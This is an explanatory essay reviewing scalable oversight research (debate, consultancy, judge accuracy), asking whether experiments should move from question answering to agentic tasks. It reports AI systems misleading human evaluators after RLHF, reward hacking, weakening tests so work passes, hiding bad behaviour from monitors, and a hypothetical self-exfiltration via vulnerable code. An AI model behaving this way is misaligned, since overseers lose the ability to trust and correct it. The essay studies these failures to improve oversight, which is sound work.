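# Should Scalable Oversight Research Move from Question Answering to Agentic Tasks?

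## What is scalable oversight, and what would the shift change?

Scalable oversight is a branch of AI safety research that studies how a weaker overseer, either a person or a less capable AI model, can accurately supervise a stronger AI system. Supervision mostly means grading the stronger system's work so that the grades can steer its training. Google DeepMind calls the field amplified oversight, and Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, describe its aim as enabling weak overseers to "provide good incentives to strong AI systems during training". Researchers have tested most of the proposed methods on questions with known answers. But the strongest AI systems increasingly work as agents, which carry out long sequences of actions with tools, and it is unclear how well the earlier results apply to them.

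Developers first train a language model to predict text. People then rate its responses, a second model learns to imitate the ratings, and the developer adjusts the first model until its responses score well. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In a cheaper variant, an AI model does the rating. Both versions rely on a rater who can tell good work from bad. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* use the analogy of a student who is more intelligent than the teacher and may learn to write answers that earn high marks while knowing that they are flawed. The developer wants a true reward R* (whether the answer is correct) but can only compute a proxy reward R (say, whether fallible annotators judge it correct). A gap between the two may do little harm in some cases, but it becomes dangerous when the errors are systematic and the model can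 predict them, because exploiting the errors then earns more reward than doing the work.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) showed this happening with a fairly ordinary training set-up. They trained a small code-writing model on programming problems and rewarded any program that passed the two simplest unit tests for its problem (a unit test runs the code on one input and checks the result against the expected output). Two tests is close to what their human evaluators used in a pilot study, where they wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. Ten students with Python experience then judged programs the model wrote before and after training. They had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. Their approval rose by 14.3 percentage points after training, while correctness, measured by the full set of about 34 tests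 per problem, barely changed. The share of wrong verdicts rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. The trained model wrote less readable programs with fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for. The effect would presumably be smaller with a better reward. The model was also tiny by current standards, though a stronger one would have more ways to make wrong programs look correct.

### The vocabulary of the experiments

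An oversight experiment needs a judge, the weaker party who gives the verdict. It also needs ground truth, the correct verdict, which the experimenters know independently of the judge. In the study above, the students were the judges and the full set of tests gave the ground truth.

The baseline is direct question answering, where the judge answers without help from the stronger system. A method that cannot beat this baseline has added nothing. In consultancy, one AI system argues for an answer, right or wrong, and the judge decides whether to accept it. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) assigned the consultant the wrong answer half of the time, to imitate the worst case in which people giving feedback cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. In "open" consultancy, the consultant picks its own answer. In *Human–LLM Deliberation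 as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in something like a consultancy.

In debate, two AI systems argue opposing positions before a judge, in the hope that each will expose flaws in the other's argument that the judge would have missed. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, give the example of a legal contract of several thousand pages. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify all of it, but if a second system points to a few defective lines, a person can check those quickly.

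The experimenters also have to make the judge weaker than the system being judged. They can hide material from the judge to create an information asymmetry, as the reading-comprehension experiments did with the passage. Or they can use a capability gap, where the judge and the system see the same material but the judge is less capable.

Verdicts have two main uses. In reward labelling, they become the training signal for the stronger system. In monitoring, they help catch bad actions by a deployed system, and the monitor is often another AI model that screens the system's inputs and outputs. The same judge could do both jobs, but its mistakes have different consequences. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) observes that in reward labelling, accepting a wrong answer teaches the system that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right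 one only withholds a reward. In monitoring, one missed action may cause all the harm. Shah, Irpan and colleagues also warn that training against a monitor could lead a system to hide its bad behaviour instead of dropping it, which is a reason to keep the two jobs separate.

### One bug, two experiments

Suppose a company's room-booking software has to decide whether two bookings clash. Under the specification, bookings clash if they share any time, but a booking that ends at ten does not clash with one that starts at ten. An AI system writes a function whose central line is `a.start <= b.end and b.start <= a.end`. This line is wrong because both comparisons hold for a booking from nine to ten and another from ten to eleven, so the function reports a clash. Each `<=` should be `<`.

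In the question-answering version of the experiment, the judge reads the specification and the function and says whether the function is correct. Under direct question answering, the judge has nothing else to go on. A consultant might argue that the function is correct by walking the judge through bookings that overlap by half an hour, bookings that coincide, and a short booking inside a long one. The function handles all of these properly, so every sentence of the argument would be true. A debate opponent could rebut the same argument with only the back-to-back case, which the judge can work out by hand.

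Elasky and colleagues tested a design close to this one on 976 competitive-programming problems. A stronger model proposed a program, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, a weaker model judged, and test cases supplied the ground truth. The researchers chose single-turn tasks because correctness is easiest to measure there. Judging even a short, fully visible program is not trivial. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model judge contest programs from the problem statement and source code. Its verdicts were right 71% of the time before they trained it for the task and 87% after.

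In the agentic version, the same faulty line is somewhere in the booking company's codebase, or repository, and the task begins with a bug report: "The system refuses my ten o'clock meeting if the room has one ending at ten." An agentic task is one in which an AI system acts over many steps with tools and changes the state of an environment. Here the agent searches the files, runs the software, edits code, reruns the tests and submits a patch, a set of code edits. Its trajectory is the record of its actions and what it observed after each one. In *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used set of such tasks, the average report is 195 words long and the average repository has about 438,000 lines of code, while the original developers' fix changes about 33 lines, so much of the work is finding the right place to edit.

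| | As a question | As an agentic task |
|---|---|---|
| What the judge sees | The specification and one function | The bug report, the repository, the trajectory and the final patch |
| What can go wrong | The function fails on some input and the judge overlooks it | The patch leaves the bug in place; it breaks other code, such as a cleaning rota that relied on the old comparison; the agent weakens a test until it passes; the agent changes something outside its task, such as live bookings |
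| How the experimenter knows the right verdict | Run the function on prepared inputs with known outputs | Run tests that fail on the old code and pass on the developers' fix, plus tests of behaviour that should stay the same; separate checks for anything the agent did outside the patch |

The bottom right cell is weaker than it looks. SWE-bench requires at least one test that the developers' fix turned from fail to pass, and it runs a median of 51 further tests on existing behaviour. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier AI systems, had four maintainers of SWE-bench repositories review AI-written patches and concluded that roughly half of those that passed the tests would not have been accepted into the software. That estimate already adjusts for the maintainers accepting only 68% of the human patches that had in fact gone in. The models date from 2024 and 2025. Some rejections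 were about style, which a question-answering experiment would not have counted as an error, but others were about bugs that the tests missed. OpenAI notes that tests can also be too strict, because developers write them to validate one particular change and not every valid solution.

### Four changes under one word

Moving from the first version of the booking problem to the second changes at least four things: the length of the work, whether actions alter an environment, how reliably correctness can be checked automatically, and, in many proposals, the training pressure on the system being judged. An experimenter can make each change without the others. The following sections examine which of them matter, since a result that seems to be about agents may really be about long documents.

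Length is the easiest to isolate. The experimenter can keep the question "is this correct?", replace the single function with the whole scheduling module, and leave out the agent. Or the judge can review a finished recording. For *AgentHorizon*, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) asked people to record themselves doing pairs of closely related computer tasks, with a median of 121 steps, and then produced failures by matching a recording with the instruction for the other task in the pair. The best AI judge reached 80.9% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures, so guessing gives 50%) on the harder items, which were selected because other models got them wrong, and 92.6% on the easier ones. Nobody in these recordings was trying to fool the judge, so the errors come from the size and detail of the record, not from deception. Length can also grow while tests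 still score the work, and the survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) lists successors to SWE-bench with longer tasks.

An agent can do harm in a single step. Told to remove a duplicate booking, it could delete both copies with one command to the live database, whereas a wrong function does nothing until someone runs it. Lù and colleagues separately count failures where the agent reaches the goal but causes harm or risk on the way, which they call "bad side effects". These account for 232 of their 850 failures. In one 195-step recording, the user completed the task but also published changelog text that the instruction had not asked for, and a strong AI judge passed it. Action adds a new problem to the extent that its effects fall outside what the judge reviews. If the booking agent works on a private copy of the repository and nothing leaves that copy before review,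 the judge can treat the patch as a long answer, even though the agent used tools.

An agentic task can have an automatic check, and a question can lack one. SWE-bench is agentic and has tests, but no test can settle "Is this a sensible way to organise the booking software?", which is a fuzzy task on which competent experts may disagree. Shah, Irpan and colleagues say that amplified oversight is unnecessary where an algorithm can verify the desired behaviour, because the developer can train on that signal directly. Oversight methods are therefore for the other tasks, where an experimenter cannot easily tell whether the methods worked. Experimenters usually get around this by taking a task that does have an automatic check, hiding the check from the judge and from training, and using it only to score the result.

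*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of training pressure, which most oversight experiments leave out. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) list as a caveat that their judge faced models that had never trained against it, since the theory of debate promises accurate supervision only once training has converged. The 2026 experiment trained a model on competition-style mathematics, with a weaker, frozen model as judge and the answer key held back for measurement. Without an opponent, the model's reward kept climbing while its accuracy fell and the judge's verdicts became less accurate. With a critic arguing against each solution, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer, and the model's peak accuracy was 74.7%, against 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when trained on the answer key itself. This small gain depended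 on limiting the critic to at most 150 words, because it had otherwise learned to win by writing at length. The model answered one mathematics question at a time, with no agentic tasks, so training alone was enough to make the judge's verdicts less accurate.

The changes may interact. Shah and Farquhar describe multi-step reward hacks, in which a system uses earlier steps to prepare for a reward it collects later, and the overseer may be unable to detect the scheme. In the booking example, an agent in training might loosen a test at step 12 and cite the passing result to the judge at step 80. That failure requires a long task, an environment to tamper with and a reward for fooling the judge, so an experiment that varied only one of the three would not produce it.

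## Why were debate and consultancy first tested on reading comprehension?

Hiding material from the judge goes back to the first proposal for debate, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018). *AI safety via debate* describes a zero-sum game in which two systems take turns making short statements and the judge picks the one that gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on the empirical claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

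Their example of counting primes shows why such a game might let a weak judge supervise a strong system. Suppose one system, Alice, reports how many primes lie below a number so large that the judge could not count them. Alice must also report the count for each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two add up to her total. If the total is wrong, at least one of the half-counts is wrong too, and her opponent Bob points to it. Alice splits that half again, and the dispute narrows until it concerns a single number, which the judge can test. The judge has only done some addition and one primality test. Irving and colleagues proved a general version: with perfect play, a judge who can only do fairly quick computations could use debate to settle any problem in a class called PSPACE, which is probably much larger than the class such a judge could settle by checking a single proposed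 answer. The judge in this argument has all the relevant information and lacks only computing power.

That was hard to test in 2018, when AI systems were weaker than people at most tasks and language models could not hold a sensible debate. Irving and colleagues instead gave the debaters information that the judge could not see, so that their advantage came from knowing more rather than thinking better. They used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, and trained a small neural network to name a digit from six of its non-zero pixels, chosen at random. This judge was right 59.4% of the time. In the debate, two programs saw the whole image, and one claimed the true digit while the other claimed a false one. They took turns revealing three pixels each, and the judge chose whichever of the two digits fitted the pixels better. The honest program won on 88.9% of images, even though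 an image counted as a loss if any of the nine possible lies succeeded. The debaters were search algorithms with full access to the judge, so this figure is closer to a measure of near-perfect play in a tiny game than a forecast for trained models.

The programs could choose misleading pixels, but they could not misreport them. Irving and colleagues considered this essential, since nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the coin stays hidden. They suggested a similar game, close to what later researchers did, in which the judge cannot see a Wikipedia page and only one word of it can be revealed. They also considered systems that act, such as one operating a robot, which would need a separate debate for each action because it can only work out each action after taking the previous one. They left this extension to future work and tested only the case where the question is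 too big to show to the judge.

### The hidden story, step by step

*QuALITY*, by Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021), made a language version practical. It consists of multiple-choice questions about English passages, mostly short stories, averaging about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The question writers and checkers had read the whole passage. Annotators with little time could answer only half of the questions, so skimming was not enough.

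One of the stories is about Si Pond, a space pilot, and the question is what clearly showed his humility. The correct answer is that he did not realise he would be a celebrity at a bar called the Kudos Room. A wrong answer is his quaint behaviour at a banquet where he received a gold watch. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) includes the arguments that hired writers made for both answers. The argument for the correct answer quoted the scene where a woman at the bar notices Si's space pin and he is disconcerted. The argument for the wrong answer quoted a line saying that he would have preferred something more tangible than the watch, and claimed that he did not care for symbols of prestige. Both quotations are genuine, and both arguments sound reasonable to someone who has not read the story.

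In the design that became standard, the experimenter keeps two of the four options, the correct one and the "best distractor", the wrong option that readers of the full text found most plausible. Each debater gets the whole story and one option to defend. The judge gets the question, both options and the debaters' speeches, but not the story. Consultancy has only one speaker. The judge picks an answer, often with a probability, and the experimenter compares it with the answer key.

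Here, debaters show the judge quotations from the story instead of pixels. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had software strip the punctuation and capitals from each quotation, search the story for an exact match, and label the quotation as verified or unverified. The judge was told to trust only verified quotations. Without this check, a debater could invent a different story in which its answer was correct, and the judge could not tell. Experimenters may also have to limit how much the debaters quote. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) allowed each debater 250 characters of quotation per turn, and the judge saw an average of about 3.5% of the story over a whole debate.

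### The reasons for the choice

QuALITY provided ground-truth answers and several human checks on each question. Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every annotator with unlimited time had answered correctly and called unambiguous, and that fewer than half of the annotators limited to 45 seconds had answered correctly. The remaining questions required careful reading but had clear answers. The labels were still imperfect. When Michael and colleagues asked their debaters afterwards about the official answers, the debaters called them completely arguable in 10% of cases and more or less wrong in another 3%. The researchers therefore estimated that even an ideal judge would score only about 92.5%.

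The questions were also cheap to use. Parrish and colleagues paid writers $18 per story, plus bonuses averaging $7.43, for about fourteen arguments. They paid judges 15 cents per question, plus 40 cents for a correct answer. Live debates between people cost much more, and Michael and colleagues needed nearly a year from the first pilots to the final results, collecting 413 sessions. Costs fell again once models could do the debating, and Khan and colleagues ran a tournament among 20 debaters on 291 questions.

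Reading comprehension lets experimenters create a knowledge gap between judge and debaters by hiding the text from the judge. The stories are fictional and mostly obscure, so general knowledge is little help. In 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. A capability gap was much harder to create with the models then available. Khan and colleagues first had GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, argue both sides of questions before a GPT-4 judge. On nine of ten question sets, this did worse than the best method using GPT-4 alone. They then had Claude 2, a weaker model from Anthropic, judge debates between GPT-4 debaters, but it did no better than it did without the debates. They suspected that Claude 2 was too poor at weighing arguments. Hiding the text allowed them to use the strongest available model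 as the judge, and it made the judge rely on the debate, which a judge with the whole question can ignore.

It was sensible to develop a method where it had some chance of working. But the researchers chose reading comprehension partly because debate had already failed elsewhere, so the later successes on QuALITY are not a fair sample of how debate performs across tasks.

People without special training can follow an argument about a short story, so researchers could recruit judges on crowd-work sites. Short stories are also long enough that some lines usually support a wrong answer, so a model can make a real case for it. Khan and colleagues found that in other question sets, such as mathematics problems, a model told to defend a wrong answer often conceded or pointed out its own error, probably because its training had rewarded honesty. A debate like that is easy to judge but doesn't show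 how the method would handle a determined liar.

### The experiments, 2022 to 2024

The first results were negative. Parrish and colleagues hired 14 writers, who produced 2,944 arguments, half of them for wrong answers, and 194 crowd workers to act as judges. The judges had only 90 seconds with the story, so that they would need help. On the questions whose wrong option had tempted both hurried and careful readers, judges with only the story were right 68.0% of the time, compared with 73.3% for judges who also had the writers' selected quotations and 71.7% for those who had both quotations and arguments. The quotations helped, but adding the arguments did not help further. Nearly a quarter of the judges who answered a follow-up survey reported distrusting the arguments.

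The researchers thought the arguments may have failed because neither writer responded to the other. A second study, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added a round of counter-arguments, and judges again did about as well without the arguments as with them. The two studies showed that short written debates did not help judges on this task, at least when the judges could search the text themselves, but they were weaker evidence about debate in general.

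Michael and colleagues changed most of this. They hid the story entirely from the judge, let the judge ask questions, and let the debate run until the judge chose to stop. Their 19 participants, who served as both debaters and judges, included 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team. A judge who ended the debate with probability p on the correct answer, after choosing to continue t times, scored log₂(p) − 0.05t. This rule rewards judges for reporting their true probabilities and slightly penalizes each extra round. The researchers also introduced consultancy as the baseline, intending it as a worst case of RLHF.

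Judges were right in 84% of the 154 human debates and 74% of the 96 human consultancies, and the debates were shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4.0. Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. Under the scoring rule, the average judge of a human consultancy would have scored better by giving even odds at the start and stopping there. These results were the first evidence that debate could help a judge with a realistic language task, but the evidence was not very strong. The difference in accuracy was only just significant (p = 0.04), and the consultancies began months after the debates, with a somewhat different set of people.

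The same study also tested GPT-4 as the speaker and found no advantage for debate. Judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy. An opponent seems to have made little difference because GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, and 74% when it defended the right one. The case for debate now depended on whether models could become better debaters, and whether judges would become more accurate as they did.

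Ansh Radhakrishnan's autumn 2023 research update described Anthropic's debate experiments with models at the level of Claude 2. In the company's earlier attempts, models had failed to engage with their opponents, so the two debaters now wrote only opening statements, without seeing each other's. The researchers used two methods to make the arguments more convincing. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N arguments and the experimenter keeps the one that makes the judge most confident in the debater's answer. Reinforcement learning trains the model itself, using the judge's preference between the two answers as the reward. Each method raised the debaters' win rates, and combining them raised the rates further. At the same time, the researchers trained the judge on questions with known answers.

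On 500 held-out questions, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a judge who saw only the question and the two options stayed at about 67%. Those percentages compare successive versions of the judge over the same range of debaters, so they reflect the judge's training more than the debaters'. The researchers showed that such training was feasible, but they found no strong relation between the debaters' skill and the judge's accuracy. Debate depends on that relation to keep working as systems improve.

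Khan and colleagues found that relation a few months later, using stronger models and best-of-N sampling but no training. With GPT-4-Turbo debaters, human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy and 60% with no help. For model judges, the figures were 76%, 54% and 48%. More persuasive debaters had a larger advantage when they defended the correct answer, and judges were more accurate when watching them, whereas more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate. Selecting debaters for persuasiveness, which requires no answer key, could therefore make verdicts more accurate. This was the clearest support so far for the idea behind debate, but it covered only debaters that had not been trained to win.

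In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small open model, Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, by having it debate copies of itself. At each turn the model wrote two alternative speeches, and they trained it to prefer the one that worked better, as measured by the judge's eventual confidence. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had trained on human verdicts, because the standard version agreed with a consultant 72% of the time. After training, the debater won 67% of its debates against other versions of itself, up from 31%, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Training a consultant in the same way made it more convincing but did not make the judge more accurate.

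Arnesen and colleagues also built tougher baselines to find out which part of debate made the judge more accurate. Over all stages of training, the judge was right 68% of the time with a single consultant. Averaging two separate consultancies, one for each answer, gave 72%. Showing the judge both consultants' speeches side by side, although neither consultant had seen the other's, gave 75%, and debate gave 77%. Most of debate's advantage over consultancy therefore came from the judge hearing both sides. The researchers found little evidence that refutation, the mechanism in the original proposal, affected the verdicts. Single-turn debates, which allow no explicit refutation, produced verdicts as accurate as two-turn debates. Still, they were the first to show that training models to win debates can make a judge more accurate, though only in one domain and by a small amount.

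### Is a hidden story a stand-in for lower ability?

The main objection to this line of work is that the judge lacks the debaters' information rather than their ability. A judge who received the story could close the gap by reading it in under an hour. Giving the same person a long proof in unfamiliar mathematics would not close the gap, because they would be unable to follow it. The overseer of a very capable system may often be in this second position. The original theory was also about this position, where the judge sees the whole question but cannot do the computation.

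The experiments strengthen the objection, since much of the benefit seems to have come from delivering evidence. In the first study by Parrish and colleagues, quotations helped the judges but arguments did not. When Khan and colleagues let debaters submit only quotations, a model judge was more accurate than when it read both quotations and arguments. In their human experiments, 67% of the wrong verdicts in debates involved a poor choice of quotations by the debater on the correct side. *L-Eval* (2023), a set of tests for models that read long documents, reuses 202 QuALITY questions and notes that extracting paragraphs is enough to solve most of the questions in the dataset. So the design largely measures whether two opposing debaters will find the right passage and show it to a judge who can understand it immediately.

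Some of the failures that theorists worry about are unlikely to occur in reading comprehension. Michael and colleagues recount that in OpenAI's earlier debates between people, mostly about physics puzzles, a dishonest debater could make a long, many-step argument that both sides knew was wrong, though neither could confidently say where the mistake was. They did not find this to be a significant problem in their own debates about stories. But a quotation can settle many disputes about a story, so their finding is only weak evidence that such arguments would not be a problem in debates about proofs or large programs.

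Khan and colleagues list as a limitation that their strong and weak models differ only in access to information, and Michael and colleagues and Arnesen and colleagues acknowledge similar limitations. The choice to study information gaps was partly practical. Anthropic wrote in its update that capability gaps were probably more relevant in the long run, but that it expected information gaps to have similar dynamics and to be easier to get working with 2023 models. The failed trials with Claude 2 as judge support the claim that information gaps are easier to work with, but the claim about similar dynamics was a guess.

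The other part of the reply is that judges' ignorance is also a problem. Michael and colleagues argue that future systems will know far more than the people judging them, and that many important questions will involve too much evidence to fit into any debate. Judges will then have to decide from selected pieces of it, as they did in the experiment. This reply is good but limited, and it also applies to agents. Someone reviewing a patch to a large repository may understand any given line of the code but be unable to read all of it.

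But that reviewer can open any file, so she is more like the judges in the first Parrish study, who had 90 seconds with the text, than like a judge who never sees the story, and in that study the arguments did not help. Michael and colleagues suggested that their debates had succeeded where the earlier ones failed because they were longer, the judge could ask questions, and the judge could not see the story. Later results count against the first two explanations, at least for model debaters: Khan and colleagues found no gain from letting judges ask questions, and Arnesen and colleagues found none from a second turn. The hidden text is therefore the most likely reason, although none of these studies varied it alone. If so, debate may help less when the overseer can look at the material herself, and how much less would depend on how long looking takes. For the case where an overseer can see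 everything but still not understand it, Khan and colleagues advised others to retry a weaker judge once better models arrived, and Kenton, Siegel and colleagues ran such a test later in 2024.

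## Did the results hold on other kinds of question?

Kenton and colleagues used 128 questions from each of nine question sets and made about five million calls to language models. They turned every question into a choice between the correct answer and one wrong answer, generally picked at random from the other options. Random selection probably made the wrong answers easier to reject than the "best distractors" of the earlier studies.

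### Nine tasks and four judges

Three of the tasks were "extractive", meaning that the debaters had a text and the judge did not. One was QuALITY, the set of short stories. Another was BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, though a model could answer many of the questions from general knowledge. The third used GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, and the debaters' text was an expert's explanation of the correct answer.

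Five tasks were "closed", with nothing hidden. GPQA appeared again without the explanation, so the same questions occur with and without an information asymmetry. MMLU covers school and college subjects, and TruthfulQA's questions were chosen because they tend to make models repeat common falsehoods. PrOntoQA is a set of artificial logic puzzles, for which the researchers produced the wrong answer by negating statements in a correct derivation. The last closed task used grade-school word problems from GSM8K, and the two options were short programs, only one of which computed the right number. The ninth task, MMMU, asks college-level questions about images that both sides can see.

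In the main experiments, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro played every debater and consultant. The judges were Gemma 7B (a small open model), GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro, and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. Debates lasted three rounds. In each round, both debaters wrote up to 150 words at the same time, and each submitted the most persuasive of four drafts. For consultancy, the researchers ran every question twice, so that the consultant argued once for each answer.

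Debate led to more accurate verdicts than this form of consultancy across the tasks. The evidence is weakest for the image task, where the researchers call the gap significant in their main text but not in their appendix. The margin is also partly due to the design, since half the consultants defended the wrong answer, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this probably makes consultancy a weak baseline.

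In direct question answering, the harder test, the results depended on the task. On the extractive tasks, every judge except Gemma 7B did better with debate than when answering alone without the text, but every judge did better still when it had the text. On the closed tasks, Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro were less accurate after a debate than on their own. GPT-3.5 was more accurate with debate (p = 0.037), and the difference for Gemini 1.0 Pro was not significant (p = 0.1). The difference on the image task was not significant either (p = 0.11).

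The researchers set aside the two judges that did worse. They thought Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from the arguments, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was as strong as the debaters, so there was no difference in ability for debate to make up for. That is reasonable, but only one of the two remaining judges showed a benefit. A p-value of 0.037 would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for testing four judges (the threshold would be 0.0125). The researchers' own reading, "small or no benefit", seems right to me for the closed tasks.

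They suggested that the judges may have been the problem. Developers train models to answer questions directly and choose training methods by the resulting models' scores on question-answering benchmarks, so models have relatively little practice at weighing two opposed arguments. If that is the cause, training the judges to judge might reveal a benefit that this experiment missed. Other changes to the setup made little difference. One round worked as well as three, picking the best of four drafts did not noticeably change accuracy, and giving the judge six worked examples did not clearly help. Asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict either made no difference or made the verdicts less accurate, perhaps because a weak judge then relied on its own reasoning and ignored better reasoning in the debate.

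The researchers also read 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest judge, got wrong. Eleven of the twelve errors on logic puzzles were logical mistakes by the judge, and the losing debater had often pointed out the flaw that the judge overlooked. On TruthfulQA, six of the twelve questions were ambiguous enough for the dishonest debater to choose a convenient reading.

Stronger debaters made the judge more accurate, as Khan and colleagues had found on QuALITY, but the effect was smaller. The researchers rated five debaters by how often they beat one another with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. On the extractive tasks, the judge was more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. On the closed tasks, the debaters' ratings were close together and accuracy varied little, possibly because a judge who sees the whole question relies less on the debaters' arguments.

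### When the speaker chooses its side

In ordinary training, a model gives the answer it prefers rather than being told to defend a wrong one. The danger is that it prefers a wrong answer and the judge accepts it. To get closer to these conditions, Kenton and colleagues built their open consultancies from existing transcripts, keeping those in which the consultant had happened to argue for the answer it would have given unprompted. In open debate, one debater argues for the answer it would have chosen and the other must oppose it. When it chose its own answer, the stronger model was correct on 88% of the extractive questions, 84% of the closed ones and 71% of those with images.

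In open consultancy the judge was about as convinced by a wrong consultant as by a right one. In open debate the judge was somewhat less accurate when the debater had chosen correctly, but much better at noticing when it had chosen wrongly. Even so, open consultancy led to more accurate verdicts overall than open debate on the extractive tasks, because a judge who always accepts the answer of a speaker who is right 88% of the time will also be right 88% of the time. On the other tasks the strongest judge did about equally well with both, and weaker judges did better with consultancy.

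So a developer who ranked the methods by accuracy would often choose open consultancy, and would then reward the model almost as reliably for its errors as for its correct answers.

### The agent score difference

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, turned this complaint into a general argument against using judge accuracy to score protocols. They imagine a protocol called OpenTrust, in which the AI system picks any answer it likes and the judge always believes it. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose its side on a sample of GSM8K questions, it chose the correct answer over 90% of the time, so OpenTrust would score above 90% without any oversight. As long as models mostly choose to tell the truth, OpenTrust would beat almost any real protocol with a weak judge.

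They also object to both usual baselines. Comparing debate with an unaided judge is unfair if debate gives the judge extra information, as it does whenever the experimenter hides a text from the judge. Comparing debate with randomly assigned consultancy mostly confirms that hearing both sides every time is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time.

What matters for training, they argue, is how much more an AI system gains by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood. They measure this by running the protocol twice on the same question. In one run the system argues for the true answer, and the judge ends up giving that answer probability p(true). In the other the system argues for the false answer, and the judge gives *that* answer probability p(false). The agent score difference is

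log p(true) − log p(false).

The two probabilities come from separate runs, so they need not add up to 1. Suppose the judge assigns the true answer a probability of 0.8 after hearing a truthful agent, and the false answer 0.6 after hearing a lying one. With natural logarithms, the difference is −0.22 + 0.51, or about 0.29, which is a small reward for honesty. This judge sides with the speaker both times, so it would be right half the time. Under OpenTrust both probabilities are 1, so both logarithms and their difference are 0. Training a system on those verdicts would give it no incentive to tell the truth, even though they were over 90% accurate.

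In simultaneous debate between identical debaters, the judge hears the same arguments whichever debater we regard as the agent, so p(false) is 1 − p(true). If the judge gives the truth a probability of 0.8, the falsehood gets 0.2, and the agent score difference is log 4, about 1.39. The measure is then a version of judge accuracy, so it leaves earlier measurements of simultaneous debate largely unchanged and mainly affects how debate compares with other protocols.

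Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 GSM8K questions, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and models from Anthropic and DeepSeek as the agents, some of which had a calculator. They replaced the logarithms with Brier scores, which use squared errors, to avoid infinite values when a probability is 0. The score is then twice the difference between p(true) and p(false), so it ranges from −2 to 2. The four versions of debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, the four versions of consultancy between 0.28 and 0.37, and the unaided judge 1.24. Their Propaganda protocol, in which the judge hears a single one-sided argument and cannot ask questions, scored 1.23. Letting the judge question the consultant seems to have lowered the score, perhaps by giving the consultant more chances to mislead the judge.

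Debate did only modestly better than the unaided judge. The best version, simultaneous debate, scored 1.42, which corresponds to an average probability of about 0.86 on the true answer, against 0.81 for the judge alone. This fits the "small or no benefit" found on closed tasks a year earlier, but a test with 100 easy questions and one judge is only weak confirmation.

I think the measure is an improvement for comparing training signals, but it has three problems. First, a judge that ignores the agent entirely can score well, as the unaided judge did here. Rewarding a system for matching such a judge might keep it honest on questions the judge already gets right, but would teach it nothing beyond them. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues therefore report a second score that also takes the accuracy of the judge's beliefs into account. Second, the measure depends on current models imitating a convincing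 liar when told to, which they may do badly. Third, it averages over questions, so a protocol could score well while rewarding one serious lie in a hundred questions. The researchers therefore propose looking at the worst cases too, such as a single piece of vulnerable code that slips through and lets a system copy itself out of its developer's control.

### A critic that may agree

Elasky and colleagues at Palaestra Research returned to the case where nothing is hidden, using stronger models. The critic was a copy of the proposer, the model that wrote the answer, and was free to agree with that answer. Their main baseline was open consultancy, so no model had to defend an answer it judged wrong, and debate could not do better merely because the consultant had been told to lie.

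Besides the 976 programming problems from CodeContests+, they used the 120 evaluation puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that links them and apply it to a new grid. An answer is correct only if every cell matches.

The metric for verdicts was macro-F1, the plain average of two F1 scores, one for correct answers and one for incorrect answers. Each F1 summarises how well a judge handles that class of answers. For correct answers, F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of correct answers the judge accepts, FP is the number of wrong answers it accepts, and FN is the number of correct answers it rejects. The F1 for incorrect answers uses the same formula, but TP is the number of wrong answers the judge rejects.

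If 75 of 100 answers are correct, a judge who accepts them all has an accuracy of 75%. Its F1 is 0.86 for correct answers but 0 for incorrect ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.43. A judge who accepts 65 of the 75 correct answers and rejects 15 of the 25 incorrect ones has an accuracy of 80%, just five points higher, but a macro-F1 of 0.73. Macro-F1 therefore penalises a judge for accepting everything, which accuracy does not do when most answers are correct.

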